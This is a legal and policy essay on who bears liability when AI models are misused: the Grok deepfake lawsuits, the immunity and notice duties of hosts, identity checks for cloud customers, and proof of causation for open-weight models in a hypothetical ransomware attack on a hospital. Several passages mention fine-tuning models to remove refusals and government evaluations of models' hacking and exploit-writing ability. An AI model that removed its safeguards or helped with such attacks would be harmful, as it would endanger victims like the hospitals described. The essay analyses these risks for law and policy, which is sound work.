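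To show breach and defect, the lawyers list measures that they say competitors use, such as removing sexual material from training data and checking each image before anyone sees it. They also quote Grok's published instructions, which by default imposed "no restrictions" on adult sexual content. Their alternative claim, that Grok had a manufacturing defect, looks weaker. Such a defect normally means that a product departs from its intended design, but the lawyers mainly argue that xAI designed Grok to behave this way.

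The financial loss is small, and courts are often cautious about negligence claims for distress alone. The complaint therefore includes claims for using people's likenesses to sell a product. A California statute sets damages for this at $750 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use.

xAI denies responsibility and attributes the images to its users, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports. It has also sued a user, a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child sexual abuse material with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the first case of its kind.

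Some of the lawsuits against the company also involve an identified suspect.

| Lawsuit | Who allegedly requested the images | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| California class action, three X users | Unidentified users | The judge refused to pause or move the case |
| Same class action, fourth plaintiff | Her father, whom police have arrested | Same ruling |
| Class action begun by three Tennessee teenagers | A man whom police have arrested | Lawyers added two plaintiffs and a second company in July 2026 |
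| A woman's suit against xAI in New York | Grok users | In July 2026 a judge refused to halt its transfer to Texas |
| Virginia and Oregon against Musk's companies | Grok users in general | The states filed on 23 November 2026 |

The rulings so far are procedural and don't settle whether xAI owed anyone a duty. In the California class action, the judge let the plaintiffs use pseudonyms (Mealey's, *Grok Deepfake Plaintiffs May Proceed Anonymously, Judge Says*, 2026). xAI then asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* notes that the fourth plaintiff, whose father was arrested, is not alleged to be an X user. The judge refused both requests (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). In the New York case, a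 different judge had declined to delay the transfer to Texas because the plaintiff had not shown that her appeal was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

When the perpetrator is known, the company can argue that this person deserves the blame, and a jury may assign them most of it. But the victim can also show exactly how the perpetrator used the model. In the Tennessee case, the man allegedly used xAI's technology through an app on his phone, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm. WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that the new plaintiffs also accuse xAI of failing to share enough information about a suspect with the authorities. If that is true, the company made the perpetrator harder to catch while arguing that the perpetrator is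 responsible for the images.

The additional defendant in that case is Stability AI, which publishes open-weight image models. Lieff Cabraser says the company trained them on abusive material and released them without adequate safeguards, and that other companies used them to build "nudify" apps. This is closer to the open-weight version of the hospital case, because the alleged carelessness happened before release and at least one other business stands between the developer and the user, as in Hamilton.

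A defendant can also win before a court considers any of this. In a 2026 case about fraudulent cryptocurrency apps, a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Google because US law gives it immunity for content that others provide, though the claimants may amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Whether that immunity covers images a company's own model generates is a separate question.

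Virginia and Oregon are avoiding most of the negligence tests by suing under consumer-protection laws. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies misrepresented their safeguards, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. Under Virginia's theory, the wrong is the company's own false statement, so the state doesn't need to identify any user. It is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, which would come to $2.5 million if a court counted a thousand. Such penalties normally go to the state, so the women in the images might receive none of the money.

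## Duties of hosts and other intermediaries

Besides a model, the hospital's attacker needed a server, a web domain and perhaps an exchange to convert the ransom to cash. Police can often find the firms that supply these even when they can't find the attacker, and one of those firms might have been able to stop the attack. Depending on the country and the service, such a firm may be immune from claims over what its customers do, lose its protection once it learns of wrongdoing, or have to identify customers before serving them.

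### What each firm can see and stop

| Firm | What it can see | What it can stop | Cost to innocent customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that runs models for customers | Prompts and replies, if it keeps them | One request or one account | Low if its filter is accurate, though security testers may suffer |
| Firm that rents out computers | Account, payment and traffic patterns, but rarely the work itself | A whole machine or account | High if many people share the machine |
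| Site that distributes weights | Files, descriptions and the uploader's account | New downloads, but not existing copies | Lawful users lose the model too |
| Social platform | Public posts and complaints | One post or account, but not copies elsewhere | Mistaken removals |
| Payment company or exchange | Payer, recipient and amount | One payment, or all of a seller's income | Delayed payments, or a lawful business with no way to charge |
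| Domain registrar | The web address and the owner's stated details | The whole address | Every page and mailbox at that address stops working |

The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many people pay a host to run them. The host can read the prompts as easily as a developer could, and can close an account in the middle of an attack. The attacker in the open-weight version of the hospital case avoided this by renting bare computers and installing the model on them.

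The firm that rented out those computers may notice that a machine is contacting thousands of others, but to learn why, it would have to search files that its honest customers, including hospitals, expect it to leave alone. So it relies mostly on complaints and usually responds by switching the machine off. If the customer is a reseller with 500 clients and one is a criminal, this can also cut off the other 499.

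Sites that distribute model weights can judge some models by their purpose. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for image models that reproduce the likeness of an identifiable person, usually a woman. A site can remove those without affecting much legitimate work, but it can't tell which downloads of a general programming model will be used for hacking.

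Payment companies can put pressure on a site that hosts AI models without examining its files. In May 2025 Civitai, one of the largest sites for image models, banned models designed to depict real people, partly to satisfy payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that within months users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models.

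### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from most claims that would treat them as the publisher of information somebody else provided. The immunity doesn't end when a victim complains.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL was immune from liability for an unidentified person's posts, even after the victim had warned it about them. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, and at one point he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The judges feared that a service liable after any complaint would remove whatever people complained about. They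 did not rule on Zeran's other complaint, that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the culprit.

The immunity has exceptions, including for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since FOSTA, some sex-trafficking claims. It also doesn't protect a company's own content, which makes it hard to apply to generative AI. Under the statute, a content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. In 2008 an appeals court found that a flat-sharing website met that definition because it had required users to answer discriminatory questions and so had helped to create the unlawful part of the content.

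An AI company can argue that the user is the author, since the model does nothing until someone types a request. Courts have also protected search engines that automatically assemble extracts from other people's pages. Others argue that a model composes new sentences and pictures. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, and the two politicians who wrote Section 230 have said they don't think it covers generative AI.

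Whether an AI provider is immune from liability for its model's output may depend on the request. If a user asks a model to correct the spelling in a defamatory letter, nearly all the harmful content comes from the user. If a user asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the idea is the user's, but the model generates the body. The argument for immunity looks weak in the second case, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

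The hospital's claim is different again because it concerns the rental firm's own conduct rather than anything published. The firm could invoke Section 230 by arguing that its customer's commands were information from somebody else. The hospital would reply that the firm was wrong to rent a machine to a stranger it hadn't checked, or to leave the machine on after a warning. Courts have allowed some claims about a service's own conduct, so Section 230 may not decide the case.

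### Protection that depends on the response to a complaint

In US copyright law, by contrast, the "safe harbours" of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protect online services from liability for users' infringements if the services meet certain conditions. One condition is having a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers. Services that store users' material must also let copyright owners report infringing material and ask for its removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. A service that ignores a valid notice risks losing the protection but doesn't automatically become liable.

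The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to all illegal content, and covers cloud and web hosting as well as social networks. A host isn't liable for what a customer stores unless the host knows about the illegality and fails to act promptly. A complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about a fabricated nude image of the complainant would probably meet that test, while a vague report of "suspicious traffic" might not.

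Under the Act, governments can't require hosts to monitor everything their customers do. But a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must tell the authorities. This duty could apply to an attack on a hospital. Regulators can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act's duties. To get compensation from a host that has lost its protection, a victim still needs a claim under national law, such as negligence.

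A duty to act on notice works best when harm continues after the victim discovers it. Since May 2026, American platforms have had to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, even if the victim doesn't know who posted them.

A complaint from the hospital would come too late to save its own records, but it could protect the next victim. Suppose the hospital tells the rental firm on Monday which of its machines is attacking hospitals, and the firm does nothing. On Friday the same machine encrypts a second hospital's records. The second hospital has a much stronger case against the firm than the first does, because the firm knew which machine to switch off and had four days to do it.

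### Cox v. Sony

American judges have recently become less willing to hold a provider liable for continuing to serve known wrongdoers. The main decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music publishers sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to share music illegally.

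Cox warned subscribers after their second copyright infringement notice and could terminate them after the thirteenth. During the period at issue, it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which employees seemed more concerned about losing subscription revenue than about infringement. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. A jury awarded Sony and the other plaintiffs $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each.

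All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Seven held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected the older test, which required knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it.

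Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the majority's reasoning. In one of her examples, a man tells an internet provider that he needs a new connection because another provider cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risking liability for contributing to his piracy. Sotomayor would have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, which could succeed if the provider was substantially certain that a particular customer would use its help to break the law. She thought the evidence against Cox did not show such certainty.

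The difference matters for AI because a host running a model may have the attacker's exact instructions, whereas Cox knew only which household's connection someone had used, not who that person was or what they were about to do. Under Sotomayor's approach, a host that read the instructions and kept the account open could be liable. The majority would still require a copyright owner to prove that the host encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

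The decision concerns copyright, so it doesn't control the hospital's negligence claim. Trademark law has an older and potentially broader rule for intermediaries, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. But a host's lawyers will certainly cite the copyright decision along with the Twitter and Smith & Wesson decisions, in which the Court used similar reasoning and refused to treat general knowledge of customers' crimes as participation in them.

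The ruling has already led copyright owners to drop similar cases against other internet providers, and one provider, RCN, has asked a court to dismiss what it calls the last of them (Van der Sar, *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*). The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over users' infringements as well. The safe harbours remain, but providers that are unlikely to be held liable have little reason to qualify for them. The majority replied that Congress had given providers a defence in the DMCA and had not imposed a duty on them.

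### Hosts that sell to criminals

Some hosts intend their customers to break the law, or at least advertise to people who plan to. The industry calls them bulletproof hosts because they promise to ignore complaints and police requests.

Even hosts that cater to criminals can be hard to convict of their customers' crimes. In 2019 German police raided CyberBunker, which rented out servers in a former military bunker to the operators of drug markets and other criminal websites. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation, which was the hosting business itself, and sentenced the leader to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding some 249,000 offences committed through the servers because it was not satisfied that they had knowingly helped with particular ones.

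Governments can impose sanctions without proving a case in criminal court. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a host based in St Petersburg, for serving ransomware and password-stealing groups. The sanctions froze any property Aeza had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it.

The sanctions don't seem to have hurt Aeza's customers much. Within weeks, security researchers saw blocks of Aeza's internet addresses move to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. In November 2025 the Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, describing it as a front Aeza had used to evade the original sanctions. Many customers could presumably have kept the same servers and addresses all summer under a different company name.

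The sanctions still made Aeza spend money on moving, and gave honest network companies a reason to refuse its business. But a government doesn't get a foreign host's servers by sanctioning it. When police seize servers, as in Germany, they also get evidence about the customers, which may help them identify people they couldn't otherwise trace.

### Identifying customers in advance

American firms that rent out computing power have no general duty to identify their customers comparable to the one banks have. When someone opens an account, an American bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and take reasonable steps to verify the person's identity, even if nothing suggests wrongdoing. It must also report suspicious transactions.

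President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to propose a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, and Trump wrote in a letter to Congress, quoted by LexBlog, that they could move to new servers and destroy evidence before officials obtained it through legal process. A rented American server also gives a foreign attacker a domestic internet address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*.

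The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal three years later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* would require American firms to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account. Firms would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which they logged in, and keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign resellers would have to follow the same rules.

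The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main rules planned for the department's export-control bureau, and the proposal isn't one of them. The department may have abandoned the idea, but it doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the proposal.

In November 2026 the department did adopt a rule on remote access to computers, but for a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding restrictions on advanced chips by using data centres in third countries. The department had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside export controls, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim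 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Companies now need a licence to supply such chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to firms based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data-centre operators therefore have to find out where their largest customers' parent companies are based. The hospital's attacker could probably run an open-weight model on a dozen chips or fewer, so the rule wouldn't help identify them.

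### What an identity check would add

The proposed cloud rule would help most with slow investigations. If German police needed ten months to get the rental firm's records through a treaty request, the records would still exist under a two-year retention period. The login addresses and payment details could be useful even if the customer gave a false name.

Attackers can get around an identity check by buying a stolen identity, which may lead police to the victim of the theft, or by taking over an honest customer's account. The technology think tank ITIF doubts that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used valid accounts to stay hidden in American networks (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). Because the rule would apply only to foreign customers, an attacker could also pose as an American, though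 firms would have to take reasonable care to check such a claim.

Resellers are another weakness. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, observes that foreign resellers of American computing services generally don't track who their customers are. The proposal would extend the duty to these resellers, but American firms would then have to make sure that small companies on other continents were checking customers' identities honestly, and resellers of stolen access to AI models wouldn't check at all.

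Suppose a rental firm has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are attackers, and spends $200,000 checking every customer's identity at $2 each. If six attackers use stolen identities or resellers, the firm learns four real names, at $50,000 each. That is little compared with the hospital's $3 million loss, provided the police can reach those four people. If nine of the ten avoid the check, the one remaining name costs $200,000, which might still be worthwhile if that person would otherwise have attacked several hospitals.

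The calculation leaves out some benefits. A few attackers may give up, and others will have to buy stolen identities from a seller who might become a witness. It also leaves out the customers who go to a foreign host and the work of handling doubtful cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, calls such checks costly, especially for small firms, and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. Hosting companies wanted to rely on customers' own statements about whether they were training the kinds of AI models that firms would have to report, according to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Such statements would be cheap to collect but would not catch customers who lied.

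Honest customers lose some privacy. The proposed definition of computing services includes free trials and small virtual servers, so it could cover a foreign dissident who rents a server for a few dollars a month to publish a blog. Even if the firm never volunteers the dissident's name, it holds a record that a government can demand or a hacker can steal.

South Korea's experience with identity checks for online comments is discouraging. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the next year, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign websites. The case for checking identity is stronger for people renting servers, because a server can be used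 to do more damage and the customer usually pays for it anyway, but storing the records carries much the same risks.

A narrower duty would keep many of the benefits. A firm could ask for little information from someone renting a small server for a website, and more from someone renting enough AI chips to run a large model. The stricter checks would cover the hospital's attacker but not most bloggers. Attackers could split their work among several accounts, so the firm would need to look for connections between them.

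### Choosing between the host and the developer

In the open-weight version of the hospital case, the rental firm is usually a better target than the model's publisher. It was still dealing with the attacker during the attack, took the payment, and could have switched off the machine. The hospital's claim would be strongest if the firm had accepted an obviously false identity or ignored an earlier victim's complaint.

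The claim would be weak if the attacker had opened a new account with a convincing stolen identity and finished within 90 minutes, about the time the agent in Argentina needed to find and exploit a flaw. Nobody would have complained yet, and the firm would have had little other reason to suspect the customer, so making the firm pay would be strict liability.

In the paid-service version, the developer is a better target than a cloud company that only supplies the developer's computers, because the cloud company knows much less about the attack. The cloud company might be able to stop the attack only by cutting off the developer, along with all of the developer's other customers. If the attacker used a copy of an open-weight model run by a different host, that host would be the better target, because it would receive the attacker's instructions.

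Payment companies and platforms can limit some harms that neither the host nor the developer can undo. A platform can stop an abusive image from spreading after a model has made it. A cryptocurrency exchange may be able to freeze a hospital's ransom payment if someone warns it within hours, although it can't decrypt the hospital's records. Making the exchange liable for a ransom it released after such a warning would give it a reason to act quickly, without making it liable for cancelled operations it could not have prevented.

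## Open-weight models and proof of causation

If the rental firm had no reason to suspect the attacker, the hospital may next seek compensation from the developer that published the model. It could then face the same problems it had with the attacker. The hospital may not know which developer to sue. The developer may be in a country whose courts won't enforce a judgment, or it may be a small group with no money.

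Even if the developer is easy to find and able to pay, the hospital has to prove which model the attacker used and how much of the harm would have happened without it. A court would decide separately whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation.

### Which model was it?

In the open-weight version of the case, no developer has a log of the attack, so the best evidence is probably on the rented computer. If police seize it before the rental firm wipes it for the next customer, they can compare the model file with published weights. An exact copy will have the same digital fingerprint as the original. Altering the file changes the fingerprint, but most of the weights usually stay close to their original values, so a specialist can often still recognise the model.

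Without that computer, the hospital has only the commands and code the agent left behind. Many models can write the same command, and a public attack framework may work with several of them. The agent's notes may include a model's name, but the attacker could have typed any name into the settings.

Some attackers could avoid renting hardware. Willison (2026) notes that someone ran Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 1.7 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. At that speed, the model would write only about 9,000 tokens in 90 minutes, which is probably too slow for an agent that has to try many approaches. A patient attacker could still use such a machine and leave no rental record.

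### Models that strangers have altered

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further. A stranger might do this to stop the model refusing requests, then publish it under a new name. The hospital may identify the altered model and still not know who altered it.

Honest businesses also build on one another's models. The programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, which it trained further through the servers of another firm, Fireworks AI. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model Inkling. Training on another model's output doesn't copy its weights, so comparing the two models' files might not reveal the connection. If somebody misused Inkling, it would be very hard to tell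 how much of its ability came from Kimi.

American product law generally excuses a manufacturer when someone else has substantially changed the product, though many courts make an exception for changes the manufacturer should have foreseen. A publisher of open weights can hardly claim that fine-tuning was unforeseeable, since many publishers encourage it. The hospital would still have to show that the harmful ability came from the original model. It probably did if the stranger only removed the model's refusals. But if the stranger trained the model to hack, the stranger is the better defendant, assuming they can be identified.

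### Developers beyond reach

Suppose police find Kimi K3.1 Pro on the rented computer. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is in Beijing. An American hospital might win by default in an American court but have trouble collecting, because Chinese courts have enforced only a few American money judgments. The hospital might have more success claiming money that American customers owe Moonshot for its hosted service.

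This problem is likely to be common, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match earlier scores by the leading closed models, whose weights are private. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Amazon could easily pay $3 million, and an American court could make it do so. A volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model under a nickname may be unidentified, live abroad and have no money. If courts made publishers liable, only those with money and a local office would end up paying, whether or not attackers preferred their models.

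### How much harm the model added

Suppose attacks like the one on the hospital succeed 2% of the time without the model and 5% of the time with it. Out of 1,000 attacks with the model, 50 succeed, and 20 of those would have succeeded anyway. The model is responsible for the other 30, or 60% of the successes:

(5% − 2%) ÷ 5% = 60%

Nobody can tell which 30 hospitals would have escaped. Without other evidence, each of the 50 hospitals can show a 60% chance that it would have escaped without the model. That meets the more-likely-than-not standard, so each recovers its full $3 million loss. Under a proportional rule, each would recover 60% of its loss, or $1.8 million.

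The result changes abruptly if 3% of attacks would have succeeded without the model, which reduces its share to 40%.

| Successes per 1,000 attacks without the model | Harm the model added | Developer pays under the more-likely-than-not rule | Developer pays under a proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $90 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| 30 | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |

The proportional rule charges the developer for the harm its model added, which is the right amount under the economic theory of deterrence. But it gives $1.8 million each to 20 hospitals that the model didn't harm, and leaves each of the other 30 short by $1.2 million. American courts have awarded proportional damages in some cases, mainly when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery, but this isn't the usual rule.

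The 60% figure is also correct only if the number of attacks stays the same. Suppose attackers could attack only 100 hospitals by hand but 1,000 with the model. They would succeed twice without it and 50 times with it, so the model would account for 48 of the 50 successes, or 96%. If AI mostly increases the number of attacks, comparing success rates alone will understate its effect.

The result also depends heavily on what "without the model" means. If it means without any AI, the 2% rate may be right. But an attacker who couldn't get this model might have used another one that succeeds 4.5% of the time. In that case, this model is responsible for only 10% of the successes, and the hospital gets nothing under the more-likely-than-not rule and $300,000 under the proportional rule.

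If ten publishers release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that removing its own model would have prevented almost nothing, even though the ten together added a great deal of harm. Courts have long made an exception when either of two causes would have been enough by itself, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. They probably would not extend that exception to a model that was available but not used in the attack.

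### Why neither rate is known

Measuring the success rates requires counting failed attacks, most of which go unreported, and knowing which attackers used AI. Even with that data, a simple comparison of attacks with and without AI could mislead, because attackers who choose AI may be less skilled or may pick harder targets.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems, but they measure what a model can do rather than how often criminals succeed with it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked backwards from the fixes to an attack that could let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer. It compromised six recent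 versions of Firefox. But Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the website, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes how British and American government testers had models attempt a full simulated attack. K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the older GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Such models therefore plausibly add to the risk for a poorly protected hospital, but nobody can convert the average step reached into a success rate such as 5%.

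### How soon an attacker could switch models

The gap between open and closed models is some evidence of what an attacker would have done without the model they used. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

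*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the difference between their estimates doesn't show that the gap widened again. Raschka's 93-day figure measures general ability, and K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch made its estimate.

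This also affects the paid-service version of the hospital case. If the attacker used a hosted model no better than GPT-5.4, the developer could plausibly argue in October that GLM-5.3 would have worked just as well. The developer of a model scoring 171 would have a weaker argument, at least if the attack needed that extra ability. A developer that carelessly ignored the same warning might therefore be liable in the month it released a model but have a good defence eight months later.

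In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had at first restricted to selected defenders, moot. A month later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap between K3 and the top American models. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 was not a substitute for those models in difficult attacks, but a weaker model may have been enough to exploit an old and simple flaw like the one in the Argentine case.

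### Two hunters and a drug

American courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't prove which of several careless defendants had hurt them. The Supreme Court of California did so in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had fired at a quail in the direction of a third, and pellets hit him in the eye and face. Both had been careless, but he couldn't prove whose gun had injured his eye. The court shifted the burden of proof to the two hunters, making each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that the shot wasn't his.

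The hospital could use this rule if police found two models on the attacker's computer and couldn't tell which one had carried out the attack, but it would have to prove that both developers had been careless. Courts are reluctant to extend the rule much further. In *Durr v. Jewitt*, a broken gate injured a child, and the family argued that the defendant's truck and other vehicles had each struck the gate. The court refused to shift the burden of proof because there was hardly any evidence about the other collisions.

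The rule also makes less sense as the number of suspects grows. Each of two hunters is 50% likely to have fired the shot, but any one of 200 possible manufacturers is probably innocent. The Supreme Court of California faced that problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Women whose mothers had taken it sued over tumours that appeared years later, when few people could still establish which company had made their mothers' pills.

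All the manufacturers had used the same formula. The court therefore let the women sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES their mothers might have taken. Each company would pay its market share of the damages unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills the woman's mother took. A company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000 of a $1 million judgment. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the amount of harm its pills had caused, even if some of its money went to women harmed by another company's pills.

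Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objected that the defendants could no more disprove causation than the plaintiffs could prove it, so shifting the burden practically guaranteed that the plaintiffs would win on that issue. The objection applies especially to publishers of open weights, because they have no record of what people do with their models. A developer that hosts its model might be able to clear itself by searching its logs for the hospital's internet addresses. A market-share rule would give such developers a reason to keep logs, but it would make open-weight publishers pay for attacks that nobody could trace.

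### Market share and criminal use

DES pills were all equally dangerous, but AI models vary in their hacking ability and in how readily they help. The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A developer that had trained its model to refuse such tasks could fairly object to paying a share of the damages.

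A model's popularity is also a poor guide to how often criminals use it. Suppose model A has 80% of users and model B has 20%, but one in 10,000 of A's users is an attacker, compared with 16 in 10,000 of B's. B then accounts for 80% of the attackers, but under a market-share rule its developer would pay only $600,000 of the hospital's loss, while A's would pay $2.4 million. The rule would also reward B's developer for attracting criminals, since it would pay for only a fifth of the harm they cause.

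Even ordinary market share is hard to measure when the product is free. A site can count downloads, but one company may download the same file hundreds of times, and people also share copies.

New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handguns in Hamilton v. Beretta, partly for similar reasons. Guns aren't identical, and people can often identify the make of the gun that caused an injury. The manufacturers had also marketed their guns differently, so some might have contributed to crime more than others. Open-weight models are harder to identify after the event than guns, but the court's other reasons apply to them fairly well.

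Two later decisions by the Supreme Court of California would reduce what the hospital could collect. In Murphy v. E. R. Squibb & Sons (1985), the court held that a company with 10% of the DES market did not have a substantial share. In Brown v. Superior Court (1988), it held that each company owes only its own share, so the victim bears the shares of any missing companies. If the publishers the hospital could reach had 60% of the market, it would get at most $1.8 million. If they had only 10%, it probably couldn't use the rule at all.

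The hospital would still have to show that publishing each model was careless or that each model was defective. Market-share liability solves the problem of not knowing which model contributed to the harm, but it doesn't make a lawful release wrongful.

### What a developer can do before release

The publisher of an open-weight model can't close an attacker's account or recall a downloaded file, so its useful decisions come before release. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and compare the model's abilities with those of models people can already download. It can also let defenders use the model first or keep the weights private.

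Moonshot tried removing training data in October 2026, after noticing that its model's hacking ability rose with further training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company attributed the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model learned by attempting tasks. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

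Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. It gave the model the program, its source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to make the program run an attacker's commands.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
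| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

According to Moonshot's own figures, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the new model would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points if Moonshot had not removed hacking material. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Much of the remaining ability probably came from learning to program well, which Moonshot wanted to keep. An outsider could also train some of the removed material back in.

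The comparison is useful to a court because it isolates one decision by the developer. Suppose another company carelessly skipped the same step, and real attacks succeeded at exactly the rates in the test. The omission would account for 9.5 of every 90.5 successes, or about 10%, far below the more than 50% that the hospital needs under the more-likely-than-not rule. The hospital might prove that the company was careless and still lose, unless it could argue that the company shouldn't have released the model at all.

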